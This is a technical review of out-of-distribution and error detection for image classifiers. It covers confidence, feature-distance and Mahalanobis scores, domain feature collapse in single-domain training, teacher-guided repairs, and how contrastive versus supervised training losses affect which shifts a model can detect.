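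Corruptions make up 375 of the 385 cells, so the count of wins mostly reflects performance on artificial damage. On ImageNet-R, a score based on how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes beat Canary on all five networks, with an AUROC of 0.856 against 0.829 on ViT-B/16. The same score did much worse than MSP on corruptions. The choice of score therefore depends on whether the classifier is likely to encounter drawings and paintings or snow and motion blur. Canary is a reasonable choice when neither is especially expected.

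Shin and Kim report that Canary helps most where MSP is weakest on clean images, so a user could predict the benefit before deployment. Their best evidence is a pair of ViT-B/16 networks that differ only in fine-tuning. The one with an AUROC of 0.878 on clean images gained 0.08 percentage points under shift, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.42. But fine-tuning changes the features as well as MSP, so the comparison does not show that the quality of MSP caused the difference.

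Removing the 512 main directions also seems to matter less than the theory suggests. When Shin and Kim varied how many directions they removed, from none to 90%, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five networks. They explain that MSP already contains the information in those directions, so leaving them in adds nothing. That is plausible, but it means a user could probably skip the step.

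**Mahalanobis distance.** The 0.4231 for ViT-B/16 is worse than guessing. On average over the shifted collections, this network's wrong answers lay closer to a class mean than its right ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues, also using a ViT, found that the same kind of score separated errors on corrupted images from right answers on clean images with an AUROC of 0.96. The two ViTs may not be the same, but the different comparisons could explain the contrast, because a score that responds to fog can separate foggy images from clean ones without separating right from wrong answers on the foggy images.

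Mahalanobis distance does not always fail at this task. It reached 0.807 on ConvNeXt-B, and even on ViT-B/16 it reached 0.800 when the images came from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and places. It was behind MSP in both cases. Its usefulness depends heavily on the network and the images, so a user cannot judge it for one combination of the two from its performance on another.

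Shin and Kim acknowledge that Canary cannot detect a shifted input whose features are typical of a wrong class. If a cartoon of a cat produces the features of an ordinary dog, MSP is high and the nearest dogs are close by, so both parts of the score indicate a correct answer. Canary improved on MSP on ImageNet-A, so many of those images evidently affect the residual, but its AUROC of 0.69 on ViT-B/16 means that it still often ranks errors above correct answers. Detecting the remaining errors requires information from outside these features, such as a check on the image itself.

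### Flagging errors or flagging shifts

Averly and Chao propose judging detectors by how well they predict the classifier's failures instead of how well they detect shift. By this standard, a detector should reject every input the deployed classifier gets wrong, including unshifted ones, and accept everything else.

The ImageNet-R figures show the problem with a fixed rule that flags every rendition. A person would have to review all of them, even though CLIP ViT-L/14 labels 88% correctly, compared with 36% for ResNet-50. A shift detector such as MSP also catches fewer renditions as the classifier improves, because a robust classifier is confident on renditions too. MSP accepts 72% of them with ResNet-50 and 96% with CLIP ViT-L/14. By the standard of OOD detection, this is a failure, although most of the newly accepted answers are right.

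Averly and Chao then used their definition to test five scores on a range of networks. The scores generally separated errors from correct answers better on more accurate networks, for both ordinary and shifted images. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, which was more accurate than the standard version but whose errors were harder to separate on ordinary images. MSP was usually the best score for detecting errors on known classes, ahead of energy and a score that combines features with logits. No score was consistently best for new classes, so the best score for one part of the task may be a poor choice for another.

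The case for flagging every shifted input is strongest when errors are expensive. Suppose that an accepted error costs as much as $m$ reviews by a person, and that the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the shifted inputs. Reviewing all of them is cheaper than accepting all of them if

$$m(1-a) > 1$$

With $m = 5$, review is better when accuracy is below 80%, so on the renditions it is better to review ResNet-50's answers and accept CLIP's. With $m = 20$, the threshold rises to 95%, and even CLIP's answers need review. Accepting only the most confident answers can work better than accepting or reviewing all of them, but only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough among shifted inputs, and ImageNet-A shows that it may not.

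A target based on errors also has practical drawbacks. Measuring success requires correct labels for images from the new conditions, which users often lack, and retraining the classifier changes the target. The target also treats lucky answers as safe. A network that recognises waterbirds by the water is right about a duck on a lake, so under this target the detector should accept the answer, even though the network will be wrong when the duck walks onto a lawn.

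Some shifts are worth detecting even if they cause no errors. Guille-Escuret and colleagues mention failed adversarial attacks, which a security team would want to know about, and generated images, which a website may need to label whatever they depict. A sudden change in brightness may also reveal a faulty camera before accuracy falls. In these cases the concern is the source of the data, so an error predictor that correctly accepts the classifier's answers would give no warning.

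A single score is a poor guide to which of these decisions to make. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, under mild conditions, different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of a given score, so no test based on that score can tell them apart. The input distributions in the proof may be artificial, but the problem also appeared in experiments with ordinary test sets. With ImageNet as the training data, a small network was given a single score for an image and had to identify which of five kinds of shift the image came from. For each of ten standard scores, it was right between 17% and 23% of the time, about as often as guessing.

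The method was right 34% of the time when given all ten scores, and 62% of the time when given a longer list of measurements taken while a diffusion model removed several levels of noise from the picture. On CIFAR-10 the advantage almost disappeared, with both the combined scores and the diffusion measurements reaching 71%, so several scores that take little compute may be enough in simpler settings.

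Averly and Chao's target is better for deciding whether to accept an individual answer, because it counts the correct answers that a shift detector discards. Shift detection can still improve that decision by showing when a threshold chosen on ordinary images no longer gives the expected error rate. In the fog example, answers with a confidence of 0.9 were wrong 40% of the time instead of 10%. A system that detected the fog could require higher confidence until someone had labelled enough foggy photographs to measure the new error rate.

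## Classifiers trained on a single kind of image

Suppose a pathology classifier is trained to identify tissue types from microscope images of the colon. The training images all have similar stain colours and cell texture. These shared properties do not help tell tissue types apart, so training need not preserve them in the network's features. If a handwritten digit reaches the classifier by mistake, the network may lack the features that would distinguish it from tissue. It may then label the digit, with high confidence, as whichever tissue type the strokes resemble.

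Training data is single-domain when all its classes share one setting, sensor or style. Domain features are the properties that distinguish these images from all others, such as the stain in images of tissue. For a classifier trained on stained tissue, a tissue type missing from the training labels is in-domain out-of-distribution (OOD), and an image of a digit is out-of-domain OOD. A person would spot the digit far more easily, and a detector might be expected to as well. Standard benchmarks rarely test this, because their training sets mix many domains.

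### A theorem about discarded information

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, proved that an idealised classifier discards all domain features. They divide an image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine the label $y$, and domain features $x_d$, which are independent of them. The network turns the image into a feature vector $z$. Mutual information, written $I(a; b)$, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. The theorem concerns features that keep everything in the image that helps to predict the label, and that minimise

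$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta \, I(z; y)$$

where $\beta$ sets the value of predicting the label against the cost of storing information about the image. For such features, $I(x_d; z) = 0$.

The proof compares all the features that keep everything relevant to the label. They have the same $I(z; y)$, so their losses can differ only through the number of bits they store. Suppose there are four equally common tissue types, and half of the slides of each type have a pale stain and half a dark one. Recording the tissue type takes 2 bits. Recording the stain as well takes 3 bits and predicts the label no better. With $\beta = 2$, the loss is 2 − 4 = −2 without the stain and 3 − 4 = −1 with it, so the best features leave out the stain.

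This result assumes full compression, meaning that training removes all information not needed to predict the label. Real networks minimise cross-entropy, which does not explicitly penalise storing information, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice.

A more serious gap is that the theorem shows that training can discard what separates tissue slides from other images, but not that it must. Mutual information depends on the distribution of the inputs, which here is the training distribution. A feature that records whether an image is a tissue slide has the value "yes" for every training image, so it contains zero bits on the training data, and keeping it adds nothing to the loss. A network with this feature would satisfy the theorem and still recognise every handwritten digit as foreign.

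Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, gives a better reason to expect the loss. A follow-up paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), analyses a linear model with this penalty. Weights on properties that do not help to predict the label only add to the penalty, so the best model sets them to zero and ignores those properties in every image, including images from other domains. The proof does not extend to deep networks, so the paper's argument for them relies on measurements of their features.

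### About as many directions as classes

Late in training, many classifiers approach neural collapse. The features of all training images in a class converge on one point, the class mean, and the means end up equally far from each other. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, so they vary along two directions. In general, $C$ class means vary along at most $C - 1$ directions. The ResNet-50 in these experiments has 2,048 features, so after full collapse on six classes, the features of its training images would differ along 5 directions and be identical along the other 2,043.

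Real networks stop short of this, and effective rank measures how close they come. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the features' total variance that lies along the $i$-th principal direction, then

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, but only about 1.2 when one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

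Yang and colleagues measured this for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each of eight single-domain datasets. On six of them, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. On the colon tissue dataset, which has six classes, the effective rank was 5.2. They call this condition domain-sensitivity collapse and treat neural collapse as its extreme form.

They also derived a limit on what nearest-neighbour detection can achieve with such features. Sort the scores of ID inputs and of OOD inputs from low to high, and let $W_1$ be the average difference between scores at the same rank. Then, according to their theorem,

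$$W_1 \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much ID and OOD inputs differ along the class directions, and $\tau^2$ is a limit on the average squared length of the part of the feature vector outside those directions. If both are small, the two sets of scores nearly coincide. (The $4\tau^2$ is too optimistic about how tight the limit is. It applies to squared distances, while the score uses plain distances, for which the proof gives a term of order $\tau$, and that is larger when $\tau$ is small.)

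The proof needs this outside part to be small for OOD inputs as well as ID inputs. Yang and colleagues measured it and found that the OOD average was higher than the ID average in 28 of 30 runs on the six collapsed datasets and in all 10 runs on the other two. These counts don't show how large the difference was, and both averages could still be tiny. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that domain information vanishes.

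A tiny difference in features can change some scores a lot. Suppose ID features have a standard deviation of 1 along the class directions and 0.01 along some other direction, and a digit lies 0.1 from the mean along that other direction. This deviation increases the distance to a neighbour from 1 to 1.005, so the nearest-neighbour score barely changes. Mahalanobis distance divides by the ID variance, so the same deviation is 10 standard deviations and adds 100 to the squared distance. In practice, a small constant added to the covariance matrix limits this amplification. If domain information is faint but present, Mahalanobis distance should still detect other domains better than nearest neighbours do, and MSP should be worst because the logits depend mainly on the class directions.

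### Results on Domain Bench

The 2025 paper introduced Domain Bench, a collection of 11 single-domain datasets covering colon and kidney tissue, satellite images, butterflies, playing cards, clothes, food, rubbish, plant leaves, rocks and yoga poses. Yang and colleagues trained each classifier on about two thirds of a dataset's classes and used the rest as in-domain OOD inputs, choosing the classes at random five times per dataset. The out-of-domain inputs came from eight other collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

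The FPR@95 figures in this section are not directly comparable with those in earlier sections, although lower is still better. Yang and colleagues define FPR@95 in the opposite direction, as the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. The 2025 paper uses the same evaluation software and also counts wrongly flagged ID images as false positives, so its figures presumably mean the same. AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD images count as positives.

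The abstract of the 2025 paper gives an FPR@95 of 53% for detecting handwritten digits from MNIST with models trained on medical images. But the paper's detailed results show that 53.0% is the average for MSP over all eight out-of-domain collections, with colon tissue as the training data. For the digits alone, MSP had 38.2%, which is still poor because a detector that catches 95% of the digits would also send more than a third of the ordinary colon images to a person.

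Frozen and fine-tuned networks differ widely in average FPR@95 over ten of the datasets, excluding the rocks. The DINOv2 network here is a small one, again pretrained without labels, and the ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Score | In-domain OOD | Out-of-domain OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 61.9 | 25.4 |
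| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 18.5 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | MSP | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |

The first two rows are the best evidence in either paper because they share a network design and a score and differ only in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the features separated other domains almost perfectly but did badly on new classes, because training without labels had done little to separate classes. Fine-tuning improved detection of new classes but worsened the out-of-domain figure from 0.9% to 25.4%, so starting with good features does not prevent the loss. Yang and colleagues also followed networks during fine-tuning and found that effective rank fell while FPR@95 generally rose.

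But the loss is partial and doesn't occur in every case. The fine-tuned DINOv2 kept an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 0.3% on colon tissue with Mahalanobis distance, and in the 2026 experiments it had 0.2% on kidney tissue. These are the two medical datasets, which fit the motivating example best. Mahalanobis distance also did better than nearest neighbours, and both did better than MSP, which is the order expected from a faint signal.

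Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors to information, turns detection results into a minimum for the information in the features. For an equal mix of ID and out-of-domain images, it gives

$$I(d; z) \ge 1 - H_b(e)$$

where $d$ records which group an image belongs to, $e$ is the share of images the detector assigns to the wrong group, and $H_b(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. Full knowledge of the group is 1 bit. On colon tissue, the ResNet-50's FPR@95 was 53.0% with MSP, which means an error rate of 29% and at least 0.13 bits. Yang and colleagues treat low minimums of this kind as a sign that little information survives. With Mahalanobis distance, however, the same network had 12.5%, which means an error rate of about 9% and at least 0.57 bits. The higher minimum is the one that applies to the features, so they retained more than half of the possible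 information, and MSP failed to use it. The 2025 paper acknowledges that poor detection can also result from inefficient use of the information.

The results also differ less from those on standard benchmarks than the paper's word "catastrophic" suggests. On Domain Bench, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an out-of-domain AUROC of 0.874 with MSP, 0.911 with nearest neighbours and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance. When Sun and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, which mixes domains, the averages were 0.909 with MSP, 0.946 with nearest neighbours and 0.865 with Mahalanobis distance. The networks and the OOD images differ, so small differences in AUROC mean little. But MSP did poorly in both settings, and Mahalanobis distance did better with the single-domain classifiers.

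Detectors are similarly uneven at detecting nearby domains. Yang and colleagues stress that ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy, had an FPR@95 of 41% in telling colon tissue from chest X-rays. Plain MSP had an FPR@95 of 3.3% on the same network. Such an X-ray could well reach a pathology classifier through a mislabelled file.

### Two repairs and what they cost

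The first repair adds a second network as a domain filter. Yang and colleagues run every image through a frozen DINOv2 and measure the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour among the training images. They flag the image as out-of-domain if this distance exceeds a limit that 99% of the training images satisfy. The remaining images go to an ordinary detector that uses the classifier's features. This uses each network for what it is good at, the frozen one for detecting out-of-domain images and the classifier for detecting new classes.

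With nearest neighbours as the second detector, the filter cut the ResNet-50's out-of-domain FPR@95 from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the in-domain figure at 64%. Out-of-domain detection improved in all five splits of each dataset. With Mahalanobis distance as the second detector, the out-of-domain FPR@95 was still 11.8%. One objection is that DINOv2 may have been trained on images like those in the test collections. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays to address this, because they consider both X-rays and colon tissue new to DINOv2. The frozen features separated the two with an FPR@95 of 0.1%.

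The user has to run a second network on every image, store its features for the whole training set and search them. About 1% of ordinary images will also fail the limit by design. Outliers in the training data can cause worse problems by raising the limit. The rock dataset includes a photo of a kitchen with a marble countertop, and such images raised the limit to 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. The filtered detector then had an FPR@95 of 52.5% on other domains. Setting the limit at 98% of the training images lowered this to 27.9% but rejected more rock images. A user could also inspect the images that set the limit, since a kitchen photo may not belong in the training set.

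**Teacher-guided training.** The second repair changes the training, so the deployed system needs only one network. Yang and colleagues use a frozen DINOv2 as a "teacher" in three steps.

1. They compute the teacher's feature vector $u(x)$ for each training image and subtract the overall mean $\mu$. Then they remove the directions along which the class means differ. The remainder, $u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})(u(x) - \mu)$, where $P_{\text{cls}}$ projects onto those directions, describes style and other variation within classes.
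2. They attach a small extra network to the classifier's features and train it to predict this remainder. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(1 - \cos)$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between prediction and target. The classifier can lower the second term only by keeping information that the labels do not require.
3. After training they discard the teacher and the extra network.

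For the ResNet-50, the average out-of-domain FPR@95 over eight datasets fell by 11 to 12 points with all three methods. It fell from 25.6% to 13.9% with Mahalanobis distance, from 35.0% to 22.7% with nearest neighbours, and from 26.4% to 15.7% with ViM, which adds to the logits the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions. The Mahalanobis result is less certain, because the appendix's figures for the eight datasets average 22.5% before and 15.6% after, a reduction of only 7 points. When the classifier was a DINOv2, its Mahalanobis figure fell by less than one point, probably because it gained little from a copy of its own starting state.

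The method adds no computation in use, but the developer has to retrain the classifier and run the teacher on every training image. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and fell by 4.1 on yoga poses. On clothes, the out-of-domain FPR@95 of MSP rose from 20% to 54%, so detection could get worse for anyone who relies on confidence alone. The best value of the weight $\lambda$ can also differ between scores, and choosing it requires OOD examples. On satellite images, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 cut ReAct's FPR@95 from 29% to 15% but raised that of SCALE, another logit-based score, from 10% to 24%.

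The filter works better than teacher-guided training where a second network is practical. On the eight datasets that the papers share, including rocks, the filter with nearest neighbours averages about 9%, compared with 23% for teacher-guided training with nearest neighbours. Neither method solves in-domain detection. After teacher-guided training, the ResNet-50's best in-domain average was still 59%, and Yang and colleagues call the problem largely unsolved. The difficulty seems to vary, since the ResNet-50's in-domain AUROC averages on Domain Bench were below 0.8, while Balachandran's best detectors reached at least 0.86 on new types of scanned document.

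### How well collapse explains the failures

If collapse causes poor detection, detection should be worse on datasets with more severe collapse. The next table compares the two using figures from the 2026 paper. "Rank ratio" is the effective rank divided by the number of classes, so values near 1 indicate severe collapse. The last two columns give the out-of-domain FPR@95 of Mahalanobis distance, in per cent, before and after teacher-guided training.

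| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy, % | Rank ratio | Variance within classes, % | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 46,650 | 99.7 | 0.86 | 1 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Clothes | 31,500 | 98.4 | 0.88 | 3 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Food | 50,250 | 52.9 | 0.97 | 2 | 52.2 | 35.2 |
| Kidney tissue | 108,060 | 78.9 | 1.06 | 7 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Yoga poses | 2,307 | 84.8 | 1.13 | 65 | 30.2 | 31.7 |
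| Satellite images | 14,625 | 99.3 | 1.15 | 7 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| Rubbish | 2,310 | 90.0 | 13.2 | 77 | 14.5 | 17.9 |
| Rocks | 1,245 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 90 | 46.5 | 33.9 |

Contrary to expectation, detection was worse on average for the two datasets that barely collapse, rubbish and rocks. Their average FPR@95 before the repair is 31%, compared with 20% for the six collapsed datasets. Nearest neighbours and MSP also did worse on these two on average. Classification accuracy predicts detection performance better than the rank ratio does. Except for kidney tissue, the datasets the network classified poorly are also the ones where its detection was poor. Eight datasets are too few to establish the cause of poor detection, but the results do not support collapse as the main cause.

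Yang and colleagues regard rubbish and rocks as natural controls that avoid collapse because images within each class vary so much. This is plausible, since a rock class can contain both close-ups and whole landscapes. However, the three smallest training sets are also the three with the most variance within classes. All the ResNet-50s trained for 300 passes through their data in batches of 256, so the rock network had about 1,500 weight updates and the colon tissue network about 55,000. Neural collapse appears late in training, so the rock network may have stopped training too early. Training on 1,245 colon images would help to separate the two explanations.

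The improvement from teacher-guided training does not closely match the rise in effective rank either. The paper presents five datasets on which higher effective rank accompanies better detection. On yoga poses, which are not among the five, effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47, but Mahalanobis detection became slightly worse, while nearest-neighbour detection improved from 34% to 28%. Teacher-guided training may help for another reason, such as passing on some of what DINOv2 learned from a much larger collection of images.

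Both papers come from one group at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and the second is not an independent replication of the first. Their nearest-neighbour results for the unrepaired ResNet-50 are almost identical (for example, 13.2% and 13.3% on colon tissue, and 31.6% and 31.5% on kidney tissue), so the papers probably share training runs, or at least use the same splits and settings.

Other work supports parts of this account. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, an added training term that pulls each class's features towards their centre, harms OOD detection. The title of *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) makes a compatible claim. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kumar and colleagues in which networks with all their weights fine-tuned did up to 7% worse on OOD benchmarks than networks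 in which only a new final layer was trained, though that study measured generalisation rather than detection.

The evidence on whether neural collapse harms OOD detection is mixed. In 2022, Haas and colleagues studied the effect of scaling a network's feature vectors to length 1. *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports that they found this scaling causes neural collapse earlier and improves OOD detection, and that paper's best method uses the same scaling. Yang and colleagues describe the same study as evidence that features close to neural collapse harm detection and that the scaling partly corrects this. If the first description is right, low effective rank alone cannot explain why detectors fail.

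A direct test would be to train the same network twice on equal numbers of images and classes, once with images from a single domain and once with images from several, then give both versions the same images from outside their training domains. This would separate the effect of training on a single domain from the effects of small training sets and low accuracy.

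## Experiments that compare instance and class discrimination

On single-domain data, fine-tuning DINOv2 with labels made it better at detecting new classes and worse at detecting other kinds of image. This suggests that the training objective affects which shifts a model can detect. Several studies have tested this by comparing instance discrimination with class discrimination. Instance discrimination trains a model to match two altered views of one image and separate them from all other images, while class discrimination uses labels to separate classes.

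### Three training losses

**Cross-entropy** is the usual loss for class discrimination. For an image with the label $y$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the right class. A cat that gets a probability of 0.9 for "cat" contributes 0.11, and one that gets 0.5 contributes 0.69. The network can lower this loss with any features that separate the classes.

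**MoCo**, short for momentum contrast, needs no labels. It makes two altered views of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring it, and turns each view into a vector of length 1. Let $q$ be the vector of one view, $k_+$ the vector of the other view of the same image, and $k_1, \dots, k_N$ the vectors of other images. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MoCo}} = -\log \frac{e^{q \cdot k_+/\tau}}{e^{q \cdot k_+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{q \cdot k_i/\tau}}$$

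The product $q \cdot k$ is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is in effect cross-entropy with every image as its own class. MoCo keeps the vectors of several thousand recent images in a queue, so the network can compare each image with many others with little extra computation. A slowly changing copy of the network computes those vectors, which keeps old and new ones comparable.

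**The supervised contrastive loss** has the same form, but it treats all images with the same label as matches. If $P(i)$ contains the other views with the label of view $i$, and $A(i)$ contains all other views in the batch, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of view $i$. There is a variant that takes the average inside the logarithm, which *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (2024) uses.

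The two contrastive losses differ in how they treat different images of the same class. Suppose a view of one cat has a similarity of 0.9 to another view of the same photograph, 0.7 to a second cat and 0.1 to a dog. With $\tau = 0.5$, the MoCo loss is 0.63 and the supervised contrastive loss is 0.83. If the network learns to tell the two cats apart, so that their similarity drops to 0.1, the MoCo loss falls to 0.34 but the supervised contrastive loss rises to 1.14.

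Neither contrastive loss produces class logits, so a developer who wants a classifier has to add a final layer after contrastive training. Until then, only detectors that use the features, such as Mahalanobis distance, will work.

### A toy case with shapes and backgrounds

Suppose each training image shows a circle or a square on one of 1,000 backgrounds. All combinations are equally common, and the label is the shape. A test image can have a new shape, a new background, or both.

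| Test image | Class discrimination | Instance discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| New shape, known background | keeps the shape features that separate circles from squares, which may reveal it | may neglect shape |
| Known shape, new background | has no need of the background | keeps the background, which reveals it |
| New shape, new background | may detect it by its shape | detects it by its background |

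With class discrimination, whether the network detects a new shape depends on which shape features it has learned. If it counts corners, a triangle falls between the circle and the square, so the network may detect it as new. A ring has no corners, so the network would probably label it "circle" with high confidence.

Background matters more in instance discrimination because it identifies an image better than shape does. Suppose MoCo compares a view with 4,000 other images, of which about four have the same background and about 2,000 have the same shape. A network that recognises only shapes has about 2,001 equally good matches, so its loss is at least 7.6. One that recognises only backgrounds has about five, for a loss of 1.6. Recognising both leaves about three and lowers the loss only to 1.1. If every photograph had its own background, recognising shape as well would not lower the loss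 further.

This assumes that the alterations preserve the background. If they recolour every view at random, colour no longer helps the network match two views, so the network learns to ignore colour. The alterations therefore determine part of what instance discrimination can detect.

Failing to detect a new shape is worse than failing to detect a new background, because only a new shape makes a correct answer impossible. An image with both should be the easiest to detect, since either one can reveal it.

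Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a similar example in which each input was two numbers instead of a shape and a background. The first number was enough to separate the two classes, but detecting the OOD points also required the second. A network with ordinary supervised training detected the OOD points with an AUROC of 0.67, and one trained with an added contrastive loss reached 1.00.

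### A direct comparison on real images

Keshtmand and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Properties and Limitations of Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared cross-entropy, MoCo and the supervised contrastive loss. They trained networks with each loss on the same ID datasets, then measured how well scores computed from the networks' features detected inputs from other datasets.

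To decide which pairs of datasets were near and which were far, they used confusion log probability (CLP), a measure that Winkens and colleagues had introduced. It uses several classifiers trained on the known and new classes together, with the right labels for both. If $c_k(x)$ is the average probability that these classifiers give class $k$ for image $x$, then

$$\text{CLP} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{|D_{\text{out}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{out}}} \; \sum_{k \in \text{known}} c_k(x)\Big)$$

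where $D_{\text{out}}$ is a set of test images from the new classes. Three such images with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 of belonging to any known class have an average of 0.3 and a CLP of −1.2. A CLP of −7 means an average of about 0.1%, so even a classifier trained on both groups hardly ever confuses them. Values closer to zero indicate near-OOD data.

An advantage of CLP is that it doesn't use the detector under test. Balachandran had to withdraw a claim about closeness because he had measured closeness with a detection score. But CLP needs labelled examples of the new classes, so it can only describe a test that someone has already chosen. It also depends on the classifiers used to compute it, since better ones confuse fewer images and make the same pair of datasets look further apart.

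The next table gives Keshtmand and colleagues' AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance, with CIFAR-10 as the training data.

| OOD images | Cross-entropy | MoCo | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.875 | 0.784 | 0.902 |

These results fit the toy case. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in both object and setting, and MoCo, which uses no labels, detected them about as well as cross-entropy did. CIFAR-100 has new objects in similar photographs, and MoCo was clearly worse at detecting these than both losses that use labels.

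Comparing MoCo with the supervised contrastive loss is more informative, because the two have nearly the same form and differ mainly in their use of labels. Labels raised AUROC by 0.042 on the house numbers and by 0.118 on CIFAR-100. Of the two losses that use labels, the contrastive one had the higher AUROC on both datasets, by 0.059 on the house numbers and 0.027 on CIFAR-100.

How well MoCo detected the house numbers depended on the scoring method. Its AUROC was 0.908 with Mahalanobis distance but 0.574 with kernel density, not much better than guessing. The features contained enough information to detect them, even though kernel density scoring failed to do so.

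Keshtmand and colleagues looked for an explanation in the singular values of the features. Each singular value measures how much the features vary along one direction, and spectral decay is how quickly the values shrink when sorted from largest to smallest. Values of 10, 9 and 8 decay slowly, so the features spread out in three directions, whereas values of 10, 1 and 0.1 decay fast because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. The researchers found that contrastive training produces several directions with high variance, which can help or harm detection depending on the detection score.

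Kernel density estimation uses distances that are not scaled by variance, so large ordinary variation along some feature directions can hide a shift along another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this variance, which may also explain its advantage on single-domain data. However, high-variance directions help detection if OOD inputs differ along them by more than ID inputs do.

In the study, OOD inputs tended to be assigned to known classes whose features are distributed much like those of the whole training set. Such a class has few features of its own, so an unfamiliar image can fit it as well as any other image can. Users could set a higher threshold for these classes, although this would also reject more correct predictions. However, one of the paper's sentences about class similarity contradicts the hypothesis it states elsewhere, so the finding needs confirmation before anyone uses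 it to set thresholds.

The "near" and "far" labels are less certain than they appear in the table. Keshtmand and colleagues call CIFAR-10 and the house numbers a far pair, but their cut-off falls between their lower and upper bounds for the pair's CLP, so the pair could be either near or far.

MoCo's result on handwritten digits is a worse problem for the general account. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and MNIST as the OOD images, its AUROC was only 0.398. The detector tended to rank the digits as more familiar than ordinary test photographs, even though the two collections look very different. The toy case predicts the opposite. This is possibly because plain white strokes on black give weak responses in a network trained on photographs, which would put them near the middle of the features. Whatever the reason, instance discrimination does not guarantee good far-OOD detection.

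Both rows of the table involve new classes, so neither tests a known shape on a new background. *CADet* (2022) comes closer by testing whether a network could tell the CIFAR-10 test set from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs of the same ten classes on which classifiers are consistently less accurate. A network trained with a contrastive loss detected the difference far better than a supervised one, as expected from the toy case. However, this was a statistical test on groups of images, so it can show that a camera's pictures have changed but gives no reason to reject any particular picture.

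### The label blindness theorem

Detectors trained without labels are attractive because labels are expensive. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves that such detectors must fail under certain conditions. It comes from the same group as *Domain Feature Collapse*, and its proof works the same way, with the roles of label and background exchanged.

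In the theorem, an image $x$ consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the unlabelled training task $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$. If features $z$ keep everything useful for this task and minimise the loss from *Domain Feature Collapse*, with $y_1$ in place of the label, then $I(x_2; z) = 0$. This means the features contain no information about $x_2$ or about any label that depends only on $x_2$. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness.

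If the task is to recognise the background, for example, the best features record the background and leave out the shape, just as they left out the stain on the tissue slides. Recording the shape would take extra bits without helping with the task.

Yang and colleagues proved that the choice of training classes passes on no information about shape if shape and background are independent. If a developer leaves out all the triangles, the remaining images have the same mix of backgrounds, so the training task and the best features are unchanged. A triangle on grass then has the same features as a square on grass, and no score computed from those features can tell the two apart better than guessing.

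Real tasks and labels are seldom completely independent, so the paper extends the argument with Fano's inequality. For a label with $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible values and a probability $e$ of guessing it wrongly,

$$H_b(e) + e \log_2(|\mathcal{Y}| - 1) \;\ge\; H(y) - I(z; y)$$

If four shapes are equally common and the features contain no information about shape, the error rate $e$ is 75%, the same as for blind guessing. With 0.1 bit of information, $e$ is still at least 58%, so features that contain very little information about the label remain unreliable for predicting it.

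The theorem assumes full compression, as *Domain Feature Collapse* does, but real networks may keep more information than their task requires. In instance discrimination, the task is to identify the image, and every training image has exactly one shape. Features that identify each training image must therefore contain full information about its shape, so the task and the label cannot be independent on the training data. The features can still fail to generalise, because a network may recognise each training photograph by its background, which is enough to infer the shape in that photograph but not in a new one. The theorem describes this failure only loosely. It is a better fit for a task such as predicting how far someone has rotated an image, because the answer may have nothing to do with the label.

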